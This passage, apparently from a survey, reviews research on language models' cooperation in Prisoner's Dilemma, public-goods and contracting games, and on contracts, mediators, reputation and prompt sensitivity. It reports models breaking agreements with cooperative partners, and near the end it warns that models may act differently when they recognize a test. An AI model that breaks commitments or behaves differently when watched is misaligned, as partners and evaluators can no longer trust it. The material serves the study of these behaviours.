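When the prompt described a single round with no further contact, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated. Gemini cooperated in 8 of 50 trials and Llama in all 50, so Llama would have earned nothing against a defector. In games with an announced length of exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round. The others passed up 2 points that they could have gained without risking punishment.

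Earlier models were sometimes much easier to exploit. Pal and colleagues describe an experiment by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello in which Llama 2 played 100 rounds against an opponent that always defected, and cooperated unconditionally after round 50.

### Does stronger reasoning make models less cooperative?

*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, by Tewolde, describes two studies from 2025 which found that language models built for stronger reasoning cooperate less. Li and Shirado observed this in social dilemmas, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models become free-riders in repeated public-goods games.

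This can be better protection or a lost opportunity, depending on the game. Suppose three players in a public-goods game have 1 token each, and the pool grows by half and is split equally. A lone contributor ends up with 0.5 tokens, while a player who keeps its token always has at least 1. In a single round with strangers, refusing to contribute is the only way to guarantee at least 1 token. Over many rounds, players could contribute conditionally and earn 1.5 tokens each per round, a third of which they forgo if all three never contribute.

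In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same protective behavior in models that don't reason step by step before answering. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each model to maximize its own points. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game in which one player invests with another, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other. When players met only once, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected nearly all the time.

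GPT-4o's results show how much cooperation lowers an agent's payoff in such a population. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates, GPT-4o averaged −0.13, while the other five models averaged between 0.09 and 0.14. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games, and in some of its written reasoning it identified the better move but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

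So stronger reasoning may protect a model in a single encounter, but it becomes a handicap if the model also defects when cooperating would benefit it. Gemini 3 Flash showed little sign of this handicap. Over many rounds with the same partner, it scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without. This compares only one pair of models, so it doesn't overturn the 2025 findings about repeated games.

### Adding contracts, mediators, reputation and repetition

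If models defect because nothing makes cooperation safe, changing the rules should change their behavior even if their goals stay the same. Tewolde and colleagues tested this by playing the same games under four kinds of mechanism:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with 80% probability after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see their new partner's recent games. In an extended version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.
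- **Mediation.** A player can let a mediator move for it. The mediator's plan is public and depends on who else has delegated.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves, and the game enforces the payments.

Mediation can make an agent both cooperative and unexploitable, even in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. A player who delegates then gets 3 against another delegator, at least 1 against anyone else, and never less than its opponent. CliqueBot offers the same protection, but with mediation neither player has to read the other's code.

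A contract can raise the security value itself. Suppose a lone defector must give its victim 2.5 points. A cooperator then gets 3 if the other player cooperates and 2.5 if it defects, while a defector gets 2.5 and 1 in the same cases. Cooperating is better whatever the other player does, and it guarantees 2.5 instead of 1. But both players must first accept the contract.

The models wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, then voted on which proposal to use. The table shows the average score of all six models when each pairing or group is equally common. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common. Tewolde and colleagues didn't run this simulation for reputation.

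| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models, games and instructions were the same in every row, so the missing mechanisms account for most of the lost cooperation. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation, since they most often cited their own gain and equilibrium play to justify their choices. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, whereas with repetition, mediation or contracts, it favoured models that cooperated successfully.

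Reputation is the exception, and it became less effective when models had more information. Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation in equilibrium when another round is likely enough, as it was here. Yet models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Under reputation, uncertainty about the other player's intentions appeared in 58% of the models' reasoning, far more often than under the other mechanisms.

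Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier to use because they state the new incentives, whereas the models have to interpret a record. The models also had no shared norm for judging each other's past moves, and the same lack undermines several of the leading eight rules when opinions are private. Giving the models a norm might produce a different ranking, so the low scores apply only to these two versions of reputation.

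Good mechanisms didn't protect every model equally. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.56, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" to GPT-4o and Qwen, which occasionally defected. Claude's score rose to 0.80 as those models became rarer. With mediation, GPT-4o scored 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate.

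The selection results are also limited to competition among six general-purpose models, none of which was built to exploit the others. Tewolde lists tests against deceptive and exploitative opponents as ongoing work.

### Contracts that nobody enforces

Payments in *CoopEval* happened automatically, but a business partner can break its word. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, August 2026) tested what language models do when a partner can do this. A customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over several weeks of payments and production. Prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing.

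Their model of a good contractor is both cooperative and unexploitable. It keeps to the contract as long as the other side does, and protects itself once it sees a violation, much like grim trigger. The language models often failed to cooperate, breaking their agreements with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes. They still broke agreements when the contracts were easier to satisfy.

Direct instructions not to defect, or institutional incentives against it, cut the defection rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models then earned considerably less, which suggests that many of the earlier defections were profitable. These results support the view that missing enforcement causes much of the conflict, but uncertainty caused separate problems. In one highly random environment, only three of nine model pairings negotiated contracts that benefited both sides. Models also rarely added clauses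 for unexpected events unless prompted to.

### Telling models that they are alike

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026) tested nine models in a single Prisoner's Dilemma and told each one how similar its partner was, from 0% to 100%. Six of them, including DeepSeek, Kimi, Gemma, Gemini and Grok models, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity. The newer GPT model defected at every level. Claude's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the reported similarity was 80%, and fell to zero at higher similarity levels.

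This kind of cooperation is easy to exploit if the similarity score is unreliable. Tewolde reports that the models responded nearly the same way whether the score came from a meaningful comparison or from random controls, and that they tended to overestimate how similar they were to other models. A defector that could obtain a high score would therefore earn the temptation payoff against most of them. The similarity-based programs described in the section on partial transparency avoid this only because their score changes when one side changes its strategy.

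### How far these tests can be trusted

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears often in language models' training data, so a model might recall the recommended answer without being able to apply the reasoning elsewhere. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in this game, and suspect this is because it is simple or common in training data. Their study and that of Pal and colleagues both used neutral labels for the moves, but a model could still recognize the familiar payoffs.

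The two-round experiment partly tests whether the models were relying on memorized answers, because researchers have written much less about strategies with longer memories. Three of the five models still produced partner strategies, so memorized answers to the one-round case can't fully explain their behavior. But Llama's strategy became exploitable, as would be expected if it were recalling answers without understanding them.

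The wording of the prompt is a more serious problem. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to Pal and colleagues' prompt made Claude Sonnet 4 switch from Forgiver to constant defection, although Forgiver earns 3 with a copy of itself and constant defection earns 1. The sentence "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" made Claude and GPT-4o cooperate unconditionally, which would earn them 0 against a defector.

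Rewording a prompt can change how much an agent cooperates, even when the meaning stays the same. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues gave models the same strategic personality in different formats and had matched pairs play ten rounds. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain description and 23.0% with a more descriptive one. The table shows the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, that each type of rewording produced.

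| Model | Format of the personality | Description of the game | Presentation of past rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

The personality's format affected GPT-5.2 nearly three times as much when two models played each other as when one model played against fixed strategies, because each model also reacted to the other's changed behavior. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should repeat an experiment under several reasonable wordings and claim no more than the results support.

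GPT-4o's results vary too much between studies for any single number to represent how cooperative it is. It never cooperated in Pal and colleagues' single-round game, but did so about half the time in Tewolde and colleagues' game. In *CoopEval*, it contributed to the public good in only about a fifth of cases. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports 99.7% cooperation from GPT-4o in groups of identical models that could contribute up to 20 tokens, but giving only about half the tokens also counted as cooperation in that study.

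Pal and colleagues note that in a study by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 behaved much like grim trigger even after the experimenters renamed the moves and changed points to dollars or coins. However, it would resume cooperating when told that the other player could make mistakes.

Good results in a simple game may not predict how an agent will behave once deployed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that a model may appear cooperative only because it is bad at pursuing its own interests. The models that cooperated in a known last round could be an example, and a more capable successor might take the 2 points. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and they are especially likely to recognize one that looks like a textbook game.

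The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes measuring an agent's properties across many tasks, such as whether it keeps commitments even when doing so is to its disadvantage, judges correctly whom to trust, and punishes exploiters. Researchers could then use games to check whether agents with those properties achieve the expected results together. The contract experiments come closer to this approach than a payoff matrix does, because they measure whether an agent keeps a promise it made in its own words.
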